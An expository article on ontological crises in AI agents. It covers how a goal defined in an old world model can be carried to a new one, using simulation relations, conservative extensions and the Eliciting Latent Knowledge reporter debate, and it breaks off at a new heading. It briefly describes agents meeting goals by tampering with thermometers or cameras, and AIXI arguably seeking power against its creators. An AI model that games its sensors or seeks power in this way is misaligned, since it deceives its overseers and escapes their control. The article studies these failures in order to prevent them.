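# Should a New World Model Simulate the Old One? Carrying an Agent's Goals Across a Change of Model

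## Goals, world models and what it means for one model to simulate another

An agent that plans ahead needs a representation of its surroundings to predict what each of its actions would do. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this representation a world model, or an ontology when they mean the kinds of things the model contains. Designers often define the agent's goal inside the world model too, by specifying how good each state of the modelled world would be. If the agent later learns enough to prefer another model, the new model may lack the terms used to define the goal. An ontological crisis occurs when a goal defined in the old model has no settled meaning in the new one.

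In computer science, simulation has a precise meaning. Roughly, one system simulates another if it can match every move the other can make. As a safeguard, a designer could require the old model to simulate the new one, or the reverse, before the agent carries its goal across. It is far from obvious whether passing such a test makes a goal any safer, and the answer may depend on the direction.

### World models and utility functions

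A world model has states, which are the ways the world could be at a given moment, and actions, which are the things the agent can do. Its transitions specify which states can follow when the agent takes a given action in a given state. Its observations are what the agent's sensors report in each state. The agent never sees the state itself and has to infer it from the observations.

A utility function U: S → ℝ assigns a number to each state in S, the set of states of one particular model. The agent looks for a policy that leads to states with high utility, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent has observed so far. U is not defined for the states of a different model.

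Peter de Blanc named the problem and gave it its usual statement in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He starts with a programmer who assigns utilities by hand and so has to understand the ontology. This is fairly easy if the programmer designed the ontology, but much harder if the agent learned it from experience. An agent limited to the hand-made ontology would not be very powerful, so de Blanc considers one that begins with an ontology its programmers understand and later upgrades or replaces it.

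His example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In the classical model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is ultimately a condition on atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The agent still has a utility function, but the function is defined in terms of things the new model does not contain, so the agent cannot rank its plans until someone or something restates the function.

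De Blanc expects that in practice an agent would spread its belief over many ontologies, but he simplifies to two, an old one in which the programmer defined the goal and a new one that the agent now considers more accurate. He proposes a map that translates new states into old ones, chosen so that each model approximately simulates the other. He presents this method as ad hoc and hopes that others will do better. Later work on translation includes *Natural Latents* (2025), which investigates what conditions on a variable in one ontology guarantee a counterpart in another.

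### Goals defined on percepts

An agent can avoid the whole problem if its goal is stated purely in terms of sensor input. Its sensors stay the same whichever model it adopts, so the goal keeps its meaning. De Blanc discusses this option before setting it aside.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the standard version in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. At each time step t, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. It maximises the expected sum of γ_t·r_t over all time steps, where the weights γ_t discount the future and have a finite total. The formula doesn't refer to any hidden state of the world. Every hypothesis about the environment makes predictions about the same percepts, so AIXI can shift its belief from one hypothesis to a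 very different one without ever translating its goal. Wyeth and Hutter extend the construction to utility functions over the agent's whole history of actions and percepts, a much larger class of goals that is immune to ontological crises for the same reason.

De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. He would rather put the intended effects directly into the utility function than leave them to an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. The temperature goal illustrates the problem, since an agent can meet a goal about thermometer readings by warming the thermometer. Wyeth and Hutter themselves grant that, because AIXI maximises reward, it would arguably seek power even if this harmed its creators, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

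*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) takes up a related argument by Ring and Orseau that agents of this kind will deliberately alter their own observations. It proposes defining utility on a model of the environment that the agent learns, but acknowledges that nobody knows what that model will be when the utility function is written. This difficulty is close to de Blanc's problem. Goals about the world are harder to game than goals about percepts, but they are less stable because they depend on how the agent divides up the world. Anyone who wants an agent to have goals about the world therefore needs some account of what should happen to those goals when that division changes.

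### Transition systems and simulation

Robin Milner introduced simulation around 1970 as a way of comparing programs. Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, treats two programs as equivalent when each simulates the other. This leaves out details such as how a program presents its data, and what remains approximates the algorithm that the programs share. Carrying a goal across a change of model has a similar aim, which is to keep the goal fixed while the underlying representation changes.

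The modern definition of simulation applies to labelled transition systems. Larsen, Schilling and Srba, in *Simulation Relations and Applications in Formal Methods*, define such a system as a set of states, a set of labels and a set of transitions. Each transition is a triple (s, x, t), which means that a transition with label x can lead from state s to state t. One can draw the system as a graph with states as dots and transitions as labelled arrows. When the system is an agent's world model, the labels are the agent's actions.

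World models also need marks on their states. From here on, "label" means only a mark of this kind, which records whatever the agent can observe in a state that both models can express, such as a sensor reading or a named feature. A world model is then a tuple (S, X, T, L, s₀), with states S, actions X, transitions T ⊆ S × X × S, a function L that gives each state its label, and a starting state s₀. To represent a noisy sensor, one can split a state into copies, one for each reading the sensor might produce there.

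De Blanc's models include a matrix of transition probabilities for each action and a further matrix that gives the chance of each sensor symbol in each state. A transition system records only which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities. It is called nondeterministic if an action can lead to more than one outcome. Leaving out the probabilities matters because two models can match each other move for move while one gives an outcome a probability close to 1 and the other gives it a probability of one in a million. That difference can change the best policy for an agent that maximises expected utility.

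In words, model A simulates model B when one can pair states of B with states of A so that paired states show the same label, and so that whenever B can make a move, A can make a move with the same action and arrive at a state paired with B's new one. In symbols, A simulates B if there is a relation R ⊆ S_B × S_A that contains the pair of starting states (b₀, a₀) and satisfies two conditions for every pair (b, a) in R:

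1. L_B(b) = L_A(a).
2. For every action x and every b′ with (b, x, b′) ∈ T_B, there is an a′ with (a, x, a′) ∈ T_A and (b′, a′) ∈ R.

The usual shorthand is B ⪯ A, with the simulating model on the right.

Larsen and colleagues also describe the definition as a game. An antagonist moves a token through B, and a protagonist must copy each move with a token in A, using the same action and landing on a state with the same label. A simulates B exactly when the protagonist has a strategy for copying every move the antagonist might make. So A can produce any sequence of actions and labels that B can, however long, even though each check covers only one pair of states and one move.

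### A worked example

In this example, a room has a heater, and an agent can either heat or wait. Both models below use the labels cold and warm and start with the room cold.

In model A, a room has two states, a₁ (cold) and a₂ (warm). Heating leads to a₂ from either state. Waiting in a₁ leaves the room cold. Waiting in a₂ may leave it warm or let it go cold.

Model B is more exact. It has one cold state, b₁, and two warm states, b₂ (freshly heated) and b₃ (losing heat). Heating leads to b₂ from any state. Waiting leads from b₂ to b₃, from b₃ to b₁, and from b₁ back to b₁.

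A simulates B, by way of the pairing R = {(b₁, a₁), (b₂, a₂), (b₃, a₂)}. The labels agree in all three pairs and the starting states form one of them. B has six moves, and A has an answer to each:

| Move in B | Answer in A | Pair reached |
|---|---|---|
| b₁, heat, b₂ | a₁, heat, a₂ | (b₂, a₂) |
| b₁, wait, b₁ | a₁, wait, a₁ | (b₁, a₁) |
| b₂, heat, b₂ | a₂, heat, a₂ | (b₂, a₂) |
| b₂, wait, b₃ | a₂, wait, a₂ | (b₃, a₂) |
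| b₃, heat, b₂ | a₂, heat, a₂ | (b₂, a₂) |
| b₃, wait, b₁ | a₂, wait, a₁ | (b₁, a₁) |

B does not simulate A, because A allows a heated room to go cold after one wait and B does not. Suppose the antagonist now plays in A and heats, moving from a₁ to a₂. The protagonist's only reply in B is to move from b₁ to b₂. Both rooms are warm, so the states still match. The antagonist then waits and picks the transition from a₂ to a₁, where the room is cold. The only waiting move from b₂ leads to b₃, where the room is warm, so the states no longer match. Both of the protagonist's replies were forced, so no other pairing of states would work.

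### Bisimulation

A bisimulation is a single pairing of states under which each model matches every move of the other. R must therefore meet a third condition, which is the second with the models swapped: for every pair (b, a) ∈ R, every action x and every a′ with (a, x, a′) ∈ T_A, there is a b′ with (b, x, b′) ∈ T_B and (b′, a′) ∈ R. In the game, the antagonist may now choose which model to move in before each round.

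This demands more than a simulation in each direction. Larsen and colleagues give a small case with two actions, a and b. From state s₁, action a leads to a state in which both actions are possible. From state s₄, action a can lead to a state just like that one, or to a poorer state in which only b is possible. States s₁ and s₄ simulate each other because the richer state can copy anything the poorer one does. But an antagonist who may switch sides still wins by moving from s₄ to the poorer state while the protagonist goes from s₁ to the richer one. The antagonist then switches and plays a from the richer state, which the protagonist can't match from the poorer one. This case depends on a missing action, but one can build others in which every action is available and the poorer state differs only in the labels it can lead to.

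### Assumptions, and the four options

The two models have the same actions and observations. De Blanc assumes this too, reasoning that motors and sensors belong to the agent's body, and leaves replaced sensors to later work. Each step in one model also corresponds to one step in the other. Verification often needs a looser correspondence. Griffioen and Vaandrager, in *A Theory of Normed Simulations*, discuss techniques in which a single step of one system may correspond to a sequence of steps in the other, some of them invisible from outside.

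Every action is available in every state. This assumption is natural for an agent, which can always send a motor command even if the command changes nothing. It also prevents a new model in which nothing can ever happen from passing the test of being simulated by the old one. Larsen and colleagues point out that any specification trivially simulates a system stuck in its first state, since such a system makes no moves that need matching.

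The assumption has a consequence when A is deterministic, meaning that each action in each state has exactly one outcome. Suppose A simulates B. For any action, B has some move, and A can match that move only with its single outcome, so that outcome is paired with a state B can reach. B therefore matches A too, and the models are bisimilar. One model can simulate another without being simulated in return only if it allows more than one outcome for some action, as model A does for waiting.

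With this in place, a designer who wants to restrict how a new model may relate to an old one has four options.

- The old-simulates-new requirement: everything that can happen in the new model must already have been possible in the old one. An agent that moves from model A to model B meets it, having learned how quickly the room cools.
- The new-simulates-old requirement: everything that could happen in the old model must still be possible in the new one. An agent that moves from B to A meets this one, having found that the tidy cooling schedule does not hold.
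- Both, either as two separate simulations or, more strictly, as a bisimulation. A new model that splits a₂ into two warm states that behave alike would be bisimilar to A.
- Neither. Let model C say that a heated room stays warm for ever. After heating once and waiting twice, B shows a cold room and C a warm one, so neither simulates the other, and a designer who insisted on a simulation in either direction would forbid the move from B to C.

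"Possible" in these statements means possible as far as the labels show. Requiring the models to match on thermometer readings is much less demanding than requiring them to match on the positions of atoms. In de Blanc's example, the stricter requirement may be impossible even to state, because the quantum model may not have positions of atoms as a feature.

A program could check any of the three positive requirements for finite models. For a system with n states and m transitions, Larsen and colleagues report that computing bisimilarity takes on the order of m log n steps and computing simulation takes on the order of mn. Deciding whether two systems produce the same sequences is far harder in general. Larsen and colleagues also warn that most interesting systems have huge or infinite state spaces, as a model of the physical world surely would.

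### Two opposite senses of "refinement"

Much of the relevant literature speaks of refinement instead of simulation, and the word points in opposite directions in different fields.

In program verification, engineers refine a specification that leaves many choices open into an implementation that settles them. Katoen (2007), in *Simulation Preorder*, gives the simplest case, where one refines a system by deleting transitions. The refined system can do only what its specification allows, so the specification simulates it. The mappings in Abadi and Lamport's *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988) go in the same direction. They take states of the lower-level description to states of the higher-level one, and behaviours the first allows to behaviours the second allows. If the old world model is the specification, a new model that refines it in this sense meets the old-simulates-new requirement.

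Stuart Armstrong, who writes about what happens to an agent's goals when its model changes, uses "refinement" in nearly the opposite sense. In his *technical model refinement formalism*, a refined model must cover every situation the old model covered, and may add situations with no counterpart in the old one. One of his examples is extending Newtonian mechanics from the Earth to the whole solar system. His usage is closer to the requirement that the new model simulate the old one, but he compares the models' situations and their probabilities, whereas simulation compares moves.

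"Simulates" has been used in both directions. The blog post *where simulation came from* (decomposition.al, 2025), which includes scans of Milner's handwritten memos, quotes him in 1970 describing how the "real" program, with its awkward but efficient data structures, simulates an "ideal" program that the programmer had in mind but never wrote. In that usage the implementation simulates the specification, whereas for Katoen and for Larsen and colleagues the specification simulates the implementation. A demand that a new model "refine" the old one, or that the two stand in "a simulation relation", is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies which model must match the other's moves.

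## What a conservative transfer of goals would have to guarantee

A simulation requirement is precise once it specifies which model must match the other's moves, but the designer still has to say what the match should guarantee. One designer might want the agent never to start a fire, while another might want it to keep open a chance of curing a disease. The same requirement may guarantee one of these without helping with the other.

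### Four guarantees

Running a world model produces a history of the labels the agent saw and the actions it took, such as "cold, heat, warm, wait, cold". A policy chooses each action based on the history so far, so the same policy can run in both the old model and the new one. An outcome is anything a history can show, such as a room going cold after the agent heated it. A designer might ask for any of the following guarantees.

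- Avoidance: if a policy was sure to avoid an outcome in the old model, it is sure to avoid it in the new one.
- Reachability: if a policy could bring about an outcome in the old model, it can still do so in the new one.
- Agreement: wherever an old state o and a new state n describe the same situation, U_new(n) = U_old(o).
- No false good: the new utility function never rates a state as good when it is in fact bad.

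In the heater example, moving from model B to model A breaks avoidance, and moving from A to B breaks reachability. Suppose the agent must not let the room go cold once it has heated it, and its policy is to alternate between heating and waiting. This always works in B, where a heated room goes cold only after two waits in a row, but it may fail in A, where a warm room can go cold after one. Now suppose the agent instead wants a heated room to be cold one wait later. This is possible in A but not in B.

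Engineers who check systems against specifications make the same distinction. *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) sorts properties into universal ones, which must hold on every run, and existential ones, which need only a single run. Avoidance concerns universal properties, which can include deadlines. A designer who wants the room warm within ten steps on every run can treat ten steps without warmth as the outcome to avoid. Some useful properties combine the two kinds. One example in the paper is that, at every point on every run, some continuation leads to a reset. A designer who wants an agent that can recover from anything needs a property of this sort, and neither avoidance nor reachability alone protects it.

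A revision that changes which histories are possible can't keep both guarantees for every outcome. If the new model allows a history the old one excluded, some policy that was sure to avoid that history no longer is. If the new model excludes a history the old one allowed, the agent can no longer reach it. A designer therefore has to specify which outcomes the agent must avoid and which it must be able to reach, unless the agent is never to learn anything about what it could observe.

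Agreement means that matching states have the same value, so someone must first decide which states describe the same situation. When the agent moves from A to B, both of B's warm states naturally match A's single warm state, and each can take its value. Agreement can be impossible when the agent moves from B to A. If the old goal gave a freshly heated room more utility than one that was losing heat, A's single warm state would need two different values.

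The condition "no false good" differs from the other three because it depends on what the designers would think of a state if they understood it, which is outside both models. Suppose the new model distinguishes a warm room from a cold room with a warm thermometer, and both states show the label "warm". Copying the old value to both states satisfies "agreement" but rates the cold room as good. A utility function that rates every state as bad never makes this mistake, but it fails "agreement" and leaves the agent with nothing to aim for.

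### Sound conditions and empty ones

A condition on two models is sound for a guarantee if the guarantee holds whenever the condition does. The same condition may be sound for avoidance but not for reachability, so calling a condition sound makes no sense without naming the guarantee.

Soundness is also easy to get. A designer could require the new model to be identical to the old one, which would guarantee avoidance, reachability and agreement but forbid the agent to learn. The opposite mistake is to set a condition that every revision meets. This happens if the designer records no features, so that every state in both models has the same label. Since every action is available in every state, every state of one model can be paired with every state of the other, and every move has a match. Any two models are therefore bisimilar under these labels. The requirement is still sound for avoidance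 and reachability, but only because the labels can't express anything worth avoiding or reaching. Few designers would record no features, but a test based on very few is nearly as weak.

A useful condition must therefore also be one that real revisions can meet, and it must rule out at least one revision that would break the guarantee.

Even a condition that passes both tests may reject harmless revisions, because soundness doesn't imply that every revision failing the condition is harmful. For example, any simulation requirement forbids the move from B to C, the model in which a heated room stays warm for ever. But if the designer fears only that a heated room will go cold, the move is safe, since that never happens in C. Forbidding the move would make the agent keep a model it no longer believes, without improving safety.

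### Two meanings of "conservative"

"Conservative" has one technical meaning in logic and another in program verification, and the two have opposite implications for a change of world model.

In logic, a theory T′ that extends a theory T is conservative if every statement in T's vocabulary that follows from T′ also follows from T. Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006) apply this idea to formal ontologies, which are sets of statements that define a field's terms, in *Did I Damage my Ontology*. They imagine a developer who adds statements to a well-tested ontology and wants to know whether the additions change what it implies about the old terms.

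In an example from Ghilardi and colleagues, a developer starts with the statement that every web service has a provider, an input and an output. She then introduces a special kind of web service, which takes at least one integer and at least one array as input, and adds that no integer is an array. Nothing new follows about web services, providers, inputs or outputs, so this extension is conservative. Next she adds that every service of the special kind also takes a user ID, and that a user ID is neither an integer nor an array. It now follows that no service of the special kind can take only integers and arrays. This extension is not conservative, because that consequence is new but uses only vocabulary she already had. Ghilardi and colleagues call the description "a service of the special kind whose inputs are all integers or arrays" a witness, because something could fit it before the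 addition but nothing can afterwards. Their algorithm finds a witness whenever an extension is not conservative, and the developer decides whether she meant to exclude it.

An extension is conservative in this sense exactly when everything one could consistently describe in the old vocabulary remains possible. A stronger version concerns arrangements of things instead of descriptions. It requires that any arrangement that satisfies the old theory can be made to satisfy the new one just by giving the new terms a meaning. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018), in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, explain that the stronger version implies the weaker one, but not vice versa. Both versions protect old possibilities, which is also the aim of the new-simulates-old requirement.

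Whether an extension is conservative depends on how much the language can express. In one of Botoeva and colleagues' examples, the old ontology says that every human eats something, and has terms for plants and for vegetarian things. The extension adds that every human eats some food and that any food that is a plant is vegetarian. It follows that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. This new consequence can be stated only in a language that can express "only", so the extension is not conservative in such a language but is conservative in a simpler one that can't. Similarly, a simulation test is easier to pass when its labels are less expressive.

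These tests can require a great deal of computation. Ghilardi and colleagues prove that, for a standard ontology language called ALC, checking the version about statements takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and the shortest witness can be triply exponential in length. Lutz, Walther and Wolter prove in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* (2007) that no algorithm can decide every case of the version about arrangements, even in ALC. Checking simulation between finite models takes much less computation.

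Verification engineers call an abstract model "conservative" if it allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. If nothing goes wrong on any run of the abstract model, nothing goes wrong on any run of the real system, but a bad run of the abstract model may be a false alarm. The method in *Model Checking and Abstraction* is conservative in this sense for a class of formulas about what happens on all runs. If the abstraction is exact, results for formulas that mention what may happen on some run also carry over to the real system.

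Model A is a conservative abstraction of model B. An engineer who checks A would find that heating always warms the room, which also holds in B. She would also find that a heated room may go cold after one wait, which is a false alarm if B is right. When an agent changes its model, the new model takes the place of the real system because it is the agent's best current account of the world. The old model is then a conservative abstraction of the new one if it already allowed everything the new one allows. This is the old-simulates-new requirement, and avoidance carries over under it.

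The move from A to B is therefore conservative by the verification standard but not by the logical one, because the agent learns that a heated room stays warm for at least one wait, a new fact that it can state with the old labels. The move from B to A keeps every old possibility but exposes the agent to outcomes that B excluded.

The logical standard would forbid much ordinary learning, since most discoveries about a familiar subject rule out something that seemed possible before. Ghilardi and colleagues accept that developers sometimes want a non-conservative extension, and study a variant that protects only a chosen part of the vocabulary. A designer could use this variant to protect only the terms in which the goal is written. Botoeva and colleagues also drop the assumption that the new ontology contains all of the old one. That assumption often fails when developers compare successive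 versions, and it would fail for an agent that gives up some of its old beliefs.

### The conservative reporter

Another use of "conservative" comes from research on getting truthful answers out of AI systems. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes developers who train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for plans whose predicted images look good. Some plans would tamper with the cameras, and the predictor may contain information about the tampering that never appears on screen. The developers want to train it to report that information. This resembles transferring a goal, because people ask the question in terms of their own model of the world, and the predictor that has to answer may represent the world very differently.

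*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post written in response, sets out what a solution would have to do. It starts with a question, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, and a set C of cases in which the question has a definite yes-or-no answer. The easy set, E, contains the cases that people can recognise as easy and answer perfectly, such as those in which a plan uses only one of the vault's actuators. Running the predictor on a case produces a trace of intermediate values, and a reporter is a simple function that turns this trace into YES or NO.

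A reporter is conservative if it never answers YES when the truth is NO, though it may answer NO when the truth is YES. This is the guarantee of no false good, applied to a single question. It suits a planner because a wrong NO wastes a good plan, while a wrong YES may approve a disastrous one. Conservativeness alone is trivial to achieve, since a reporter that always answers NO is conservative for every question. That reporter is ruled out if we also require helpfulness, which means answering YES in at least one case outside E. According to the discussion of the post, a method could memorise the training cases and refuse all others if it did not have to be helpful, and could answer at random if it did not have to be conservative.

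### From one new case to an oracle

The post defines an automated ontology identifier as a method that finds a conservative and helpful reporter from labelled cases in E. The method may assume that the predictor's trace contains enough information for some simple function to serve as such a reporter. The definition allows this assumption because the task would otherwise be impossible for some predictors, such as a giant lookup table with nothing useful inside.

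Helpfulness demands only one new case, but the post argues that one may be enough to go much further:

1. Start with an easy set E₀ and let B₀ be the cases in it where the true answer is YES. The method finds a reporter that answers YES on a set B₁.
2. Both sets contain only cases where YES is correct, so their union does too. Because the reporter is helpful, the union contains at least one case outside E₀.
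3. Add the new cases to the training data, which gives a larger easy set E₁. Train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and apply the method again.

The reporters together answer YES if any one of them does. If the developers can always find a suitable predictor while some of C is outside the easy set, the process can't stop until the easy set covers all of C. At that point the developers have an oracle, built from a finite set of easy answers, that answers the question correctly in every case.

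The post doesn't show that the process ever gets that far. One reader illustrated this with another of the post's examples, a reporter that judges whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology. Suppose the easy set contains only essays below a certain length, and each new reporter removes one space from the end of an essay and then consults the previous reporter. The rounds can continue forever, each adding new cases, but even in the limit the reporter gains only the ability to ignore trailing spaces.

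The writers present the oracle as a reason to doubt that automated ontology identifiers exist. They argue that people's values affect how they extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. In their example, the organisers of a paragliding event separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have revised their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. An oracle would have to make many such choices, but its training data contain only answers to factual questions, so it is hard to see how it could have learned the relevant values.

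The writers argue that the system would need knowledge of people's values even to know when to stop before reaching such cases. Their example is a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy and then starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would be harmless. Training cases that show diamonds and dogs in various positions wouldn't reveal that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond.

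The writers say that they have found no formal contradiction and that either half of their argument could be wrong. But they believe no method can meet both requirements using a finite set of answers from a restricted range of cases.

### Replies to the iteration argument

One reader objected that the meaning of C changes partway through the post. It first limits C to cases with a definite answer, which should exclude a diamond ground to dust, but later raises concerns about cases where the answer depends on what people want. The oracle never has to judge these cases if C leaves them out. If C includes them, it was never plausible that developers could always find a suitable predictor, so the strange conclusion is no surprise. Another reader suggested letting the reporter answer "ambiguous", so that a planner could choose only clearly acceptable plans. This weakens the argument considerably,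 although the mirrored dog remains a problem for any system that has to recognise ambiguity by itself.

Other readers questioned whether the process would continue. One proposed that any training set has a natural closure, which includes at least the logical consequences of its answers, and that the process might halt there. *Eliciting latent knowledge* asks for a way to get answers that people can't check, and a method that did this for many cases and then stopped would still be valuable. The writers' case against such a method depends on the less formal half of their argument, the claim that the method couldn't determine where to stop.

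The process is also fragile if reporters are only nearly perfect. One reader imagined a vault with 20 on-off actuators, which have about one million possible settings, half of them safe. If a method adds one setting per round with an error rate of 1 in 1,024, its chance of finishing without a mistake is about 1 in 10²²³. The writers suggested requiring several reporters, trained on different sensors, to agree before a case counts as a YES. Another reader answered that the reporters' errors might coincide, in which case agreement would add little.

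The most damaging reply is that two possible worlds could give the same answers on the whole easy set, and the same data to the reporter, yet differ on some further case. A reporter that must never be wrong when it says YES has to answer NO on that case, however many rounds the process runs. The writers responded that this reasoning would make all statistical learning impossible. That seems mistaken, because ordinary learning aims for a low error rate on cases like those in training and doesn't promise that a particular kind of error will never occur. They are more convincing when they say that nobody knows how much the easy cases determine about the rest. If the easy cases do determine the remaining answers, the rounds are just a slow way of working out what the data already implied.

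The same reasoning limits what a simulation requirement can guarantee. Two teams could build the same heating agent, with the same old and new models, labels and utility function, even though one wants a warm room and the other is testing thermometers and only needs the thermometer to be warm. If the transferred goal counts a cold room with a warm thermometer as good, that is a false good for the first team but correct for the second. A condition that depends only on the models and their labels will hold for both teams or for neither, so it can guarantee no false good only if the transferred goal doesn't count such states as good or the designers supply more information about what they wanted.

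## Requiring the old model to simulate the new one

Suppose a designer knows what can happen in the old model, has decided which outcomes she would accept, and has checked that the agent's policy leads only to those. The old-simulates-new requirement should appeal to her. A new model that meets it may settle questions the old model left open, but avoidance carries over because the new model can't add any course of events that she had no chance to review, at least as far as the labels show.

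### Every new run is an old run

Let O be the old model, N the new model, and π a policy. A run under π is a history that begins in a model's starting state and continues indefinitely, with π choosing every action. If O simulates N through a pairing R, then every run of N under π is also a run of O under π. The proof builds the matching run of O one step at a time.

1. R pairs the starting states n₀ and o₀, so they show the same label. The two histories therefore agree before the agent has done anything.
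2. Suppose the histories still agree after k steps, and R pairs the current states n_k and o_k. The policy depends only on the history, so it picks the same action x in both models.
3. Suppose x now takes N to some state n_{k+1}. By the definition of simulation, x can take O from o_k to a state o_{k+1} that R pairs with n_{k+1}. These two states show the same label, so the histories agree after k + 1 steps.

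Repeating steps 2 and 3 extends the match to the whole run. Every run of N under π is therefore also a run of O under π, so whatever holds on every run of O under π also holds on every run of N under π.

Baier and Katoen (2008) prove the same result for systems without a policy in *Principles of Model Checking* and point out an exception. If N can reach a dead end, the matching run in O may have to continue, so the complete runs differ. Here N has no dead ends because every action is available in every state.

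Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, prove a more general version. They use a formal language called ∀CTL*, which can express what happens next, always or until some event on every run from a given point, but not that something happens on at least one run. If O simulates N, every ∀CTL* statement that holds in O also holds in N, provided it uses only labels the models share. For finite models without dead ends, Katoen also gives the converse, that O simulates N if all such statements carry over from O to N. A designer who wants to preserve all of them therefore can't use a weaker requirement.

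Control engineers rely on a similar result when they design a controller on a simplified model and then use it on the real system. The controller chooses the action and the environment determines the outcome. *Alternating Refinement Relations* extends simulation to such games with a relation called alternating simulation. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) explains that when this relation holds, engineers can turn any controller for the simplified model into one that meets the specification on the real system. Since O and N have the same actions, requiring O to simulate N already gives an alternating simulation, with O as the simplified model.

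These controllers usually read the system's state, whereas π reads only the history. A policy written in terms of O's states is harder to carry over. If R pairs each new state with exactly one old state, the agent can look up the old state and take the action the policy prescribes there. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) uses this method. But if R pairs a new state with several old ones, the right action may depend on which of them applies. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) gives an example in which a controller that needs only the current state of the simplified model can't be turned into one that needs only the current state of the real system.

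### Bounds on utility

The same argument limits how much a change of model can alter the value of a policy. Suppose the utility of a run depends only on its labels and actions, and on nothing else about the underlying states. Let worst_O(π) be the lowest utility of any run of O under π, or the greatest lower bound if no run is the very worst, and let best_O(π) be the highest. Define worst_N(π) and best_N(π) in the same way. The runs of N are a subset of the runs of O, and the minimum over a subset can't be lower than the minimum over the whole set, nor can its maximum be higher. Therefore:

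worst_O(π) ≤ worst_N(π) ≤ best_N(π) ≤ best_O(π)

The utility of every run of π in N lies between worst_O(π) and best_O(π). If N also assigns probabilities to its runs, the expected utility of π in N lies between worst_N(π) and best_N(π), and so within the old bounds too. It may still be far below the expected utility of π in O.

Robust decision-making has a probabilistic counterpart to the lower bound. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers the set of all plausible transition probabilities, such as those consistent with a limited dataset, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. If the true probabilities lie in the set, the policy can't do worse than this worst case. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) uses this fact to prove its policies safe. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) shows that for a certain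 kind of set, the bound holds from every starting state. The bounds for O and N likewise hold from any point in a run, because R pairs the states the two models have reached by then.

### A vessel that may burst

In one example, an agent can heat a vessel or wait. The sensor can report warm, hot or burst, and the vessel starts warm. In the old model, heating a warm vessel either leaves it warm or makes it hot, waiting changes nothing, and a hot vessel stays hot. No state in the old model shows a burst vessel.

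Suppose the utility of a run is 4 if the vessel ends up warm, 10 if it ends up hot and −100 if it bursts, and that each time the agent heats the vessel subtracts 1 from this. The table compares heating once with never heating, in the old model and in three possible new models that differ from the old one only in what heating does to a warm vessel.

| Model | Result of heating a warm vessel | Heat once: worst | Heat once: best | Never heat | Does the old model simulate it? |
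|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | warm or hot | 3 | 9 | 4 | – |
| Always hot | hot | 9 | 9 | 4 | yes |
| Never hot | warm | 3 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| May burst | warm, hot or burst | −101 | 9 | 4 | no |

The always-hot model passes because the old model can match its one heating move. The may-burst model fails at the first heating because the old model has no burst state to move to. The may-burst model's worst case of −101 is far below the old bound of 3.

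The never-hot model also passes, because the requirement protects against new harms but allows any loss of opportunity. This model removes the only outcome that made heating worthwhile. If the old model gave heating a 90 per cent chance of making the vessel hot, the expected utility of heating once falls from 8.4 in the old model to 3 in the never-hot model.

It can also break a guarantee that depended on more than the transitions. Suppose the designer assumed that a vessel heated repeatedly must eventually become hot. The old model's transitions allow a run in which the vessel stays warm for ever, so she ruled that run out separately. If the agent keeps heating, that is the only run in the never-hot model. Computer scientists call a guarantee that something good eventually happens a liveness property. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) extends several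 simulation relations so that they preserve liveness properties as well as safety. Grumberg and Long build such assumptions into their definition of simulation. They call the runs that satisfy the assumptions fair and require the simulating model to match every fair run with another fair run, a test the never-hot model would fail.

The may-burst model fails only because the sensor can detect a burst. If a burst vessel still read warm, the model would pass, and the value bounds would hold only for a utility function that counts the burst vessel as warm.

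### The best policy can change

The bounds apply to a fixed policy, but an agent that adopts a new model will usually plan again. Suppose the agent ranks policies by their worst case. In the old model it never heats, because that guarantees 4 while heating once guarantees only 3. In the always-hot model, never heating still guarantees 4, but heating once guarantees 9, so the agent starts heating.

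This change is harmless, but others are not. In a different old model, heating bursts the vessel with probability 1/10 and otherwise makes it hot. An agent that maximises expected utility never heats, because heating once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 − 1 = −2. A new model has the same transitions, so it passes a simulation test in either direction, but it puts the probability of bursting at 1/1,000. Heating once is now worth 8.89, so the agent heats, and will burst about one vessel in a thousand. The old guarantee still holds for the policy of never heating, but the agent no longer follows that policy.

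To make the guarantee cover whatever the agent does, a designer can let the agent choose only among policies that were sure to avoid a burst in the old model. Those policies remain safe in any new model that passes the test. But this restriction may exclude other policies that are safe in the new model. If heating never bursts the vessel in the new model, heating is safe by the agent's current beliefs, but the agent still can't do it.

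The restriction's drawbacks may be worth accepting if the new model is wrong. Any successor that only removes a danger passes the test, whether or not the danger is real, and the agent may then drop its precautions. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) constructs a case with only two candidate models, in which the best policy for one does much worse in its worst case than a policy chosen with both in mind. The gap grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the step before. No policy's gap can grow faster than that, so planning for the wrong model can be about as bad as choosing a policy at random.

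### Informative models are easy to break

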